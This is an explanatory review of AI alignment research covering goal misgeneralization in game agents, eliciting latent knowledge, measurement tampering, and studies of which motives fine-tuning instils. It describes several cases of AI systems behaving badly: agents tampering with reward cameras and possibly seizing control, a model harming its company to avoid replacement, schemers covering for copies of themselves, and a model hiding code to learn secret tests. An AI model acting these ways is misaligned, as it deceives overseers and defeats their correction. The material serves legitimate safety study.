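In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result in the second maze. The two studies differ in several ways, and either result may depend on the particular shapes and colours used. For Brown and Young, the cross influenced later choices most and black influenced them least. It would therefore be unsafe to conclude that networks generally prefer either colour or shape.

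Agents also kept some preferences from the first stage of training, even for features that the second goal lacked. If both goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, that feature became more important to the agent, and it learned to value the second goal's shape less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences significantly, so knowing only an agent's last training stage is not enough to predict its goal.

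Brown and Young also propose a way to predict these preferences before testing an agent. They describe the agent by a few numbers that determine its preferences, then simulate how each stage of training would change those numbers. They report that the method predicts well, even for kinds of training sequence that they had not used to fit it. However, the mazes are very small, and the agents' possible goals differ only in colour and shape.

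### When distinguishing levels are rare

Designers who can't predict an agent's inductive bias can try to make training penalise every proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask which training objectives would do this. They scale returns between 0 and 1, and call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return more than C below the best possible for the intended goal. Other policies that are optimal for the proxy may still do well on the intended goal in that level.

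As in the first section, α and β are the shares of such levels in training and in deployment. We assume that the proxy causes no loss in any other level. V(π; Λ) is the average return of policy π under the intended goal in a mixture of levels Λ. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise this average over the training levels, but in practice the result falls slightly short of the maximum, say by at most ε.

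The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

*V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(·; Λ_train) − ε*

and

*V(π; Λ_deploy) < max V(·; Λ_deploy) − βC*.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In training, this policy loses nothing in most levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

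For example, if α is 1%, β is 90% and C is 0.5, the proxy policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average can't rule this policy out. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find it, since that again depends on the network's inductive bias.

The alternative objective uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level θ:

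*G(π; θ) = max V(·; θ) − V(π; θ)*.

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and chooses the mixture of levels where its average regret is highest. Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy for which this worst case is as small as possible. The second theorem says that if

*max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε*,

then

*V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(·; Λ_deploy) − ε*.

The agent in this theorem can see the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has an average regret of at most ε in every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. In the example, the proxy policy has a regret of more than 0.5 in some levels, and the opponent can choose one of those levels every time, however rare they are.

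This guarantee holds only if the opponent can choose the levels that will occur in deployment and the reward function is correct in those levels. Nobody needs to know what the proxy is. If the agent can see only part of a level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

An opponent that looked for low returns instead of high regret would do much worse, because it could choose unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze, about 80% of the levels the opponent stored were unsolvable in most versions of the experiment, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents failed even in ordinary levels. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when the best possible return is zero.

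### Training against an opponent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid worlds, each with a mouse as the agent. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, where ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mixture. In the corner game and in Keys and Chests, the agents pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. CoinRun agents had improved greatly at 2%, so there seems to be no single safe percentage.

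The proxy's prominence in the agent's input also matters. In the dish game, the researchers deliberately gave the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the agent more likely to pursue the dish. When the input included each position once, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with very few distinguishing levels.

Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of levels in the dish game distinguished the two goals, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower percentages, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most of the adversarial methods.

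Those methods approximate the opponent in the theorem with a store of 4,096 levels. The simpler one, a form of prioritized level replay, alternates between two activities:

1. Draw new levels from the usual mixture, estimate the agent's regret in each, and keep those with the highest regret.
2. Train the agent on levels from the store, and update the estimates.

If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. These levels accumulate in the store, so the agent plays them far more often than it would under the usual mixture. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so it can make many similar levels from one useful one.

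In the corner game, all the adversarial methods avoided the proxy when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some still did so at lower percentages. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, was highly reliable in all three games at every nonzero percentage tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in every level. A program could calculate that return for these small mazes, but it is rarely available elsewhere. The practical substitute is the agent's best score so far in a level minus its current average there. This failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with these estimates did worse than ordinary training. An agent is unlikely to do well by chance in a level with only three chests, so its best score there stays low and the estimated regret is small. The opponent then passes over the levels the agent most needs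 to train on.

The store also can't fill with distinguishing levels if none arise. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never moved the cheese away from the corner, so it had none to store when the usual mixture contained none. In a further experiment, ACCEL could put the cheese anywhere, and the agents learned the intended goal even from that mixture. The designers had to provide a level editor that could move the cheese away from the corner, but they didn't have to know that the corner was the proxy.

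A good average success rate can also hide failures in specific cases. The researchers tested some of the corner-game agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions, and certain agents still failed at some of those positions.

### Learning without rewards in the new cases

Adversarial training needs levels where pursuing each of the two goals leads to different behaviour, with correct rewards for those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Other methods don't use these rewards, but they need another way to determine which goal is right.

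*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests keeping every model that fits the training data and asking a person what to do when the models disagree. In a level with the coin on a ledge, one model might have the agent climb while another had it run underneath, so the agent would stop and ask. An agent that acts only when all the models agree may ask too often to be useful. If it averages their outputs instead, its behaviour depends on the weight each model starts with.

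A bigger problem is that the models may all make the same mistake. Langosco and colleagues found the same proxies when they repeated the training from different random starting points. Ten CoinRun agents trained this way would probably all run past the coin, and we could mistake their agreement for evidence that they had learned the right goal.

Lee, Yao and Finn address this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) by training several classifiers that must agree on the labelled examples but disagree on new, unlabelled ones. A few extra labels then show which classifier to use. Applying this to CoinRun would require images of levels with the coin in other places, but not the rewards for reaching it. One of the models would also have to learn the intended goal, but two models could disagree because one relies on the wall and the other on the floor, with neither using the coin.

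Concept extrapolation, which Armstrong and colleagues applied to CoinRun, also uses no reward information from the new levels. It aims to find the different ways a concept from training could extend to cases where its usual features no longer occur together. "What earned the reward" could then mean the coin or the end of the level, and something still has to choose between these meanings. If the game continued after the agent picked up the coin, the agent could satisfy both by getting the coin and then running to the end. An agent that has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line can't satisfy both, so its designers would have to say which one they meant.

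It may also be possible to influence the agent's inductive bias directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention 2023 work by Starace that gives agents a description of the task in ordinary language. Telling an agent to "get the coin" gives it a reason, beyond the reward, to favour the coin. This depends on the agent having learned what "coin" refers to. If it learned the description only in levels with the coin at the end, the description could be as ambiguous as the reward.

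If nobody can find a distinguishing level before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite 2024 work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty for asking an expert for the best action. This needs an expert who knows the intended goal and can answer in time. It also assumes that the agent will find a situation unfamiliar when the goals call for different actions. The agent could ask many unnecessary questions about new background art, but it might ask none about a coin in a new place if its network had never learned to represent the coin separately from the wall.

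## Aiming at the world or at the report of it

In CoinRun, the game itself computes the reward, so the reward always reflects whether the character touched the coin. Many other training signals are reports of what happened, such as a camera image or a person's rating. Whenever the report is right, a system that aims to achieve a result earns the same reward as one that aims to make the evaluator believe it did. Similarly, a thermostat could be regulating the room's temperature or its sensor's reading, but a householder can find out which with a second thermometer. The two aims are harder to tell apart when the evaluator has no other way to check.

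### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault whose equipment is too complicated for people to operate well. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may show a diamond because the diamond is there, or because the plan replaces it with a fake or tampers with the camera.

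The AI must in some sense take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly in the second case. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report such facts when people can't observe them. The simplest proposal is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it still answers honestly in harder ones.

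Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two give the same answers as long as people are right. If people make mistakes that a simulator can copy, training favours the simulator.

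Christiano and colleagues agree that more cameras would help but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera.

### Training on cases that fool an observer

The training could instead include cases where the person watching is wrong but somebody else knows the truth. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, but the observer thinks of only three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training.

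However, a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, still gives the right answer. It would fail only later, if the AI fooled the camera using a physical effect that no person knew about. AI assistants could teach people more science, which would allow harder training cases. But the predictor may still learn things that the assistants could explain only with far more computation than it took to train the predictor.

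Each set of harder cases therefore rules out one simulator but leaves another that simulates a better-informed person. A reporter can aim at what the labeller would say, no matter who the labeller is.

### The engineer's mistakes

Friedl and colleagues prove several results about this problem, using the code-checking program from the first section as their example. D is the program's answer ("correct" or "faulty"), Y is the truth and E is the engineer's label. The developers want to reward the program when D = Y, but they can only reward it when D = E.

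Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the program considers most probable. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and they mislead him. But the paper proves that if a program is capable enough and sees enough to work out the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. For such a program, rewarding true answers would also reward honesty, provided the developers could always recognise a true answer.

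What the developers actually reward depends on the engineer's mistakes. In this illustration, the program can recognise every fault in the code:

| Engineer's labels in training | Reward for honest answers | Reward for predicting the label |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong on a random 2% of the code | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong on every timing fault, which 2% of the code has | 98% | 100% |

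Random slips do no harm here because nobody can foresee them, so the best prediction of the label is still the truth. A mistake is "learnable" if the program can identify cases where the engineer's most likely label is wrong. If the engineer missed 30% of timing faults and nothing showed which ones, the program's best answer would still be "faulty", but if the engineer missed 60%, it would be "correct".

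Theorem 5.1 covers the last row of the table. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal for the training reward is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a broader term that includes the human simulator.

This guarantee applies only to optimal agents. The honest program in the table falls only 2% short of optimal, so training that stops a little early could still produce it. For an agent that is optimal only in training, the proof establishes only that it is dishonest about the questions the engineer gets wrong. A program that tells the truth about everything except timing faults would also earn full reward, and it might go on to report other subtle faults that the engineer would miss.

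### Perfect labels are not enough

In the first row of the table, the engineer makes no mistakes in training. Theorem 5.2 shows that the program may still turn out to be an evaluation simulator, provided that the engineer would make mistakes in some situation outside training. The argument has four steps:

1. Consider a program whose goal is to match the engineer's label, and which does this as well as possible everywhere.
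2. In training, the label is always true, so this program's answers are also the best possible for telling the truth.
3. A training method that may produce any program with optimal answers in training may therefore produce this one.
4. When the program meets code with a fault that the engineer would miss, it answers "correct".

Lemma 1 generalises this to any two goals that coincide in training, provided that in some new situation every policy that is optimal for one goal does very badly by the other. A training method that may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training may then produce one with the wrong goal. The lemma therefore applies to CoinRun as well as to code.

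Economists can design incentives that reward honesty. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. Such incentives don't solve the problem for developers. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers need a system that stays honest when nobody is rewarding it for a particular answer.

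### How much depends on indifference

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise. In Friedl and colleagues' definition, a training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A method that produced honest programs 999 times out of 1,000 would still count as indifferent if the developers couldn't rule out the other result. The theorem therefore excludes certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely an evaluation simulator is.

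Real training methods do favour some goals over others, as the game-playing agents showed. Developers who knew that their method favoured honest programs strongly enough to exclude simulators would escape the theorem. Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would create such a preference, and found a possible failure for each one:

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
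|---|---|---|
| Being complex | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is very large, translating it may be more complex still |
| Using a lot of computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | The human reasoning that training calls for may be cheap to copy |
| Relying on late steps of the prediction | The simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe may be clear before what is true |
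| Working with many predictors | The translator fits only one, but the simulator fits any that produces a video | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense with any other |
| Giving inconsistent answers in similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | A reporter could work out how to look consistent |

The third failure can occur when a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter that can answer as soon as either "it is safe" or "people will think so" is certain finishes earlier than one that waits for the truth, so a penalty on late steps would favour the wrong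 reporter.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about limiting computation. Simulating a person who makes very hard inferences would take a lot of computation, while a translator could look up what the predictor had already worked out. They couldn't rule out a set of training questions that would give the translator a decisive advantage.

They reject a strategy if they can describe any case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that still work for systems much more capable than people. The failures in the table therefore don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a simulator. In 2021, they hoped to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues, writing in 2026, offer no solution.

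Evidence from inside the system could also help tell the two goals apart, since the impossibility result covers only training that depends on behaviour. If a tool could detect whether a code checker was predicting the engineer's reaction, developers could discard the checkers that did so, even if their answers in training were perfect. But if developers trained the checker to get good readings from the tool, those readings would become another report. Being honest and looking honest to the tool would earn the same reward whenever the tool was right.

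Friedl and colleagues also make some assumptions that favour the developers. They assume that the program and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question has a clear meaning to both. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it doesn't see enough. If the program's concepts didn't match ours, it might be unclear what would count as an honest answer to some questions.

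### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

In these examples, training determines which of the two goals a system ends up with. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that doesn't know what its reward measures but can experiment to find out.

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two models can explain the agent's past rewards: a distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which it is the number in the camera's image.

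The agent can separate the two models by holding a card in front of the camera:

| Situation | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box shows 0.6, nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box shows 0.6, card reading 1 covers the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

This is a perturbation test that the agent runs on its own reward. The test has only one possible result, because everything the agent receives passes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

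An agent that accepts the proximal model and wants as much reward as possible has reason to control what the camera sees. Holding up a card for an afternoon wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen therefore thinks the agent's best plan, if it could carry it out, would be to take over the world and use all available resources to protect the camera's input. In an article for The Decoder, he and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive if a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind were deployed.

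The argument depends on assumptions, which Cohen lists in the interview:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
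5. It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control over the source of its reward.

A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent expects 0.6 per step from improving the world, and could get 1 per step by controlling the camera if the proximal model is right. If it gives that model a 1% chance and has 1,000 steps left, the test has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, which would justify giving up a step's reward to run it. If the chance is one in a billion and only five steps remain, the expected benefit is 0.000000002, which is too small to justify running the test.

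### Where the argument could fail

Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than a model in which the agent is on Earth, playing on a computer that people could tamper with. It would also be hard for the agent to test the difference by making chess moves. He expects the assumption to hold for agents whose work already requires them to understand computers and cameras, since the proximal model then adds little complexity. But the argument depends on some measure of complexity to compare the models, and no theorem guarantees that a trained network would favour models that are simple by that measure.

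An interviewer suggested that designers could cover the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly different proximal model, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Like the harder cases in the vault, this rules out one version of the proximal model but leaves another. The new version is more complicated, though, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough such steps could make the agent dismiss the proximal model altogether.

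Another interviewer asked why the agent would stop at the camera when it could change its own code or memory. In Cohen's view, setting a memory cell to the maximum wouldn't be enough, because the agent would still expect people to shut it down the next day. Even an agent whose target was entirely inside the computer would have a reason to control what happened outside it.

A more basic objection is that an agent can discover where its reward comes from without changing what it wants. If its goal is a high number on the box, it can accept that its reward follows the camera and leave the camera alone. The card test matters only to an agent that is trying to get reward, whatever the reward turns out to be, and training doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. Reward shaped the CoinRun agent, but its behaviour gives no sign that it pursued reward rather than the right-hand side of the level.

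Cohen accepts that an agent could do well at some narrow tasks without reasoning about what it should accomplish, but he argues that agents acting generally in the world will need such reasoning because they will often have to work out what earns reward as they go. This is a stronger reason to expect such an agent to learn about its reward than to expect it to want the reward for its own sake. An agent could treat reward as evidence of what people want and stop trusting that evidence once someone covers the camera. Whether training tends to produce one kind of agent or the other is an empirical question.

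Designers could also try to make one of the assumptions false. Cohen says he has created a design for which the second assumption fails, though he doesn't expect ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to lead to it. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches, along with their concerns about each. These include agents that care only about the near future, agents that avoid risk, and agents that imitate people.

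### Tests for tampering

Measurement tampering occurs when a system manipulates the measurements people use to judge its results. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) created a set of test problems for detecting it with existing AI systems. They thought researchers could do much of the remaining work with the systems of the time, and asked for better benchmarks and detection techniques. They also wanted experiments that train a system to act and then measure directly whether it succeeds. Detecting tampering in prepared examples differs from preventing it in a system that chooses its own actions.

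Later in 2023, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues extended Christiano and colleagues' approach to language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*. Friedl and colleagues cite the “quirky” models as models with hidden knowledge that researchers can use to test elicitation methods. Such models help because the researchers know what an honest answer would be, which they wouldn't know in the cases that matter most.

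*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training. The model learns how its answers should differ between weaker and stronger evaluators, and when it is in use, its developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. The hope is that the model already has the relevant knowledge. As evidence, the paper cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right.

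The method uses differences between evaluators, much as invariant learning uses differences between environments. But it has to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator in training, and the training data fit more than one extrapolation. In the vault example, "an ideal evaluator" could mean one who knows whether the diamond is there, or one who examines the video perfectly and is still fooled by it.

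## Language models trained on examples that fit two motives

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly by fine-tuning it, or training it further on example conversations. The examples often fit more than one motive, just as CoinRun levels with the coin at the end fitted more than one goal. But a language model can also read explanations of why someone would behave as the examples do. Two studies from 2026 tested whether these explanations can determine which motive the model learns.

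### Reasons for preferring cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used chats in which an assistant states its preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. The assistant might have these preferences because it favours things that are cheap and easy to find, because it favours things associated with America, or just because it likes those cheeses.

The experimenters started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a language model trained only on general text. They trained one copy on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between training on general text and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

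The first copy then preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results held on average over four training runs, and copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly.

Documents in praise of American things might make a model more pro-American without affecting what it learns from cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked for this when they repeated the experiment on six models. They calculated

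*T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)*,

where T is how often the model expresses the value. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% with the documents and 52% with the chats. If it reaches 62% with both, the two effects simply add up and the result is zero. If it reaches 75%, the result is 13 points, which suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the chats.

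Of the twelve results (two per model), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's result was 16 points for pro-American values but −4 for affordability, within the margin of error. The replication used one training run per condition and couldn't reproduce every detail of the original, but it suggests that the documents don't reliably determine what a model learns from the cheese examples.

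### Choosing a crew by rule or by price

Baines and colleagues also built their own test, set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk may follow a charter or maximise profit. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year goes first, and further rules break ties. The charter doesn't mention cost, but a clerk that maximises profit picks the crew with the lowest quote.

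Suppose two crews qualify. One has made 12 voyages this year and asks for 900 coins, while the other has made 9 and asks for 1,350. Following the charter means choosing the second crew, while maximising profit means choosing the first. If the second crew lowered its price to 800, both motives would lead to choosing it. The experimenters could make the motives agree or conflict by changing only the prices.

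Their main model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. Different copies read documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. Each copy then trained on 8,192 examples. In some versions both motives fitted every example, and in others the experimenters replaced 164 of them, or 2%, with examples that fitted only one motive. The table shows what the copies chose in new cases where the motives conflicted:

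| Documents | Fine-tuning examples | Charter's crew | Cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | all fit both motives | 90% | 7% |
| Profit | all fit both motives | 5% | 92% |
| Unrelated | all fit both motives | 37% | 55% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 38% | 46% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour the charter | 77% | 9% |

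In the remaining cases, the model chose some other crew or gave an unreadable answer.

When all the examples fitted both motives, the documents largely determined which one the model followed. This didn't hold at every model size, since a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters usually chose the cheapest crew regardless of which documents it was given.

The 164 examples had a larger effect than the documents. Only the model trained on documents about the charter reversed its choices, although Baines and colleagues describe a reversal in both directions. The model trained on documents about profit still chose the cheapest crew somewhat more often than the charter's crew.

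This sensitivity is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples fit both motives, and so give no reason to prefer either. If the documents made the charter a thousand times more likely than profit, and a clerk that follows the charter would mistakenly pick the cheapest crew in one conflicting case out of ten, then by Bayes' rule, three conflicting cases in which the clerk picked the cheapest crew would cancel the documents' effect. Language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but 164 such cases are a lot of evidence.

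This sensitivity to a few examples was useful in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels made agents much better at pursuing it. It is a problem if the 2% are labelling mistakes by people or programs. Five times as much midtraining on the charter raised the share of charter choices after training on those mistakes only from 13% to 17%.

### What the model says and what it will pay

Baines and colleagues found that questioning the models did little to reveal the change. They compared the two models that had read about the charter, one with the 2% of profit examples and one without. They quizzed both on the charter's rules, asked how they would pick a crew, and asked about other situations, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier or to one that a fairness policy favours. The two models answered much alike, although one followed the charter in 90% of conflicting cases and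 the other in 13%.

Baines and colleagues compare this with a finding by Qi and colleagues (2026), who deliberately trained a model to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward but was indistinguishable from an ordinary model in chat evaluations.

In the main experiment, the charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues then ran a more informative test, setting this ratio to different values, much as the mink researchers varied the weight of a door. Without the profit examples, the model kept choosing the charter's crew as its price rose, but with them it chose that crew much less often at higher prices.

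The second model may therefore still give the charter some weight when following it costs little extra. But a model that chooses only by profit could produce a similar pattern if it sometimes made mistakes comparing close prices. Adding a third crew at the same price as the charter's crew could separate these explanations. A model that gives the charter some weight should choose the charter's crew more often than the third crew, whereas pricing mistakes alone should lead to both being chosen equally often.

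### Explanations, demonstrations and rewards

The documents about the charter contained many worked examples of clerks applying it, so the models may have learned from these examples rather than the explanations. Baines and colleagues tested this with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. It chose the charter's crew in 22% of conflicting cases after reading unrelated documents, 37% after reading documents that only described the charter, and 65% after reading documents with worked examples.

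Models also had trouble with rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. In one experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but two of the charter's seven deciding rules never determined the choice. In new cases that depended on those two rules, reading about the charter raised GLM's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53%. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%.

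Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence further. The model received rewards for its own choices instead of seeing correct answers, and the two motives again agreed in every training case. When the model answered without written reasoning, reading about the charter made a difference of only about 8 percentage points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. This may be because rewards strengthen whatever successful method a model already uses most, and comparing prices is easier than applying the charter.

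When the model did reason in writing, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often used the charter's rules to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. If it had forgotten them, it might still have been trying to follow the charter, so its written reasoning doesn't show which motive it had.

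### How far the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious kind of behaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Midtraining on documents about why a model shouldn't protect itself in such ways, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written reasoning, cut the rates to 48% and 14%.

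Baines and colleagues reproduced the low rates and then replaced some of the fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the documents. In the first model, Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the examples were contradictory, and to 67% at 20%. Without the documents, 2% contradictory examples produced a rate of 65%. The rate changed more gradually in the second model, Qwen3-32B. The documents therefore reduced harmful actions in this test, but less so as the share of contradictory examples increased.

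Li and colleagues conclude that explaining the intended reasons can control which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. Baines and colleagues agree that this works in simple cases, but don't think public evidence shows it solves the main difficulties of training powerful systems. The two conclusions are compatible, because the cheese chats contained nothing that favoured one value over the other. For developers, the disagreement is about how often their own training data favour the wrong motive.

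The 2% test is severe because all 164 examples were wrong in the same direction and came from the same task that the experimenters later used to test the model. Scattered errors might do less harm, although the documents also lost most of their influence when 10% of the examples favoured each motive. Baines and colleagues note that most of their results come from a single training run per condition, and that AI companies may have better methods.

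A single run may be a poor guide because the motive a model learns can depend on accidents of its earlier training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of models saved at different points during training on general text. In one test, a model saw three arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Both "do the arithmetic" and "add one to the last answer" fit the examples, but the first gives 8 and the second gives 4. One model did the arithmetic on 81% of such problems at one point in its training, on none a little later, and on 82% a little after that.

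Fine-tuning had similarly unstable effects. When Wen and colleagues trained the saved copies to write insecure code, some became more inclined to make harmful choices in general and others slightly less. Larger models were more stable on easy tests but still switched back and forth on harder ones. A developer who repeats a training recipe on a slightly different starting model may therefore not get the same motive. This instability doesn't explain the effect of the 2%, which Baines and colleagues found in several models.

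### Three kinds of motive that earn the same reward

Experimenters chose the charter and profit as motives in advance, but in ordinary reinforcement learning nobody lists the possible motives. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model to work out which motives training could produce.

The idea starts from a causal chain. A model's actions earn reward, and reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to those actions. These tendencies then influence what the model does when people use it, and its behaviour there affects later events. A motive can aim at different points along this chain and still lead to the same actions in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that could all do as well as possible:

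- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it in the chain, such as having its tendencies survive training.
- A schemer wants something further along, such as power after its release, and earns reward because this helps it get there.
- A patchwork, or "kludge", consists of many narrower drives that happened to earn reward, such as pleasing users or making tests pass.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. Cheating like this doesn't show on its own whether a model is a reward-seeker, a schemer or a patchwork. A reward-seeker might cheat to get a high score, and a schemer might cheat so that training doesn't replace it. A patchwork might have a habit of looking for hidden tests because doing so had worked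 before.

The motives predict different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. One proposed test offers a model full control over its own training in an isolated computer and tells it honestly that this is a test. Another asks it to watch a copy of itself for misbehaviour. In idealised cases, the predictions are roughly these:

| Motive | Offered control of its reward | Asked to watch a copy of itself |
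|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | sets its reward to the maximum | reports misbehaviour if that earns reward |
| Scheming | declines, so that developers still release it | may cover for the copy |
| Patchwork | depends on which habits the situation triggers | depends on which habits the situation triggers |

Even reward-seeking covers several goals that usually coincide. One model might choose actions to maximise total reward over a whole task, while another might choose each action to maximise the discounted future reward that follows it. If there is only one reward, at the end of the task, they behave alike. Suppose instead that they can take 5 points now or 6 points ten steps later. The first model would wait for the 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second would take the 5, because the later reward is discounted to about 2.1.

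The behavioural selection model doesn't determine which of the three families of motive will result, since all of them can earn the same reward. Redwood Research argues that training may favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to keep working out that reward serves its long-term goal. This extra reasoning is never needed in training, so it might fade. But if developers train away every sign of reward-seeking, they may end up with a motive that is harder to notice, such as scheming.

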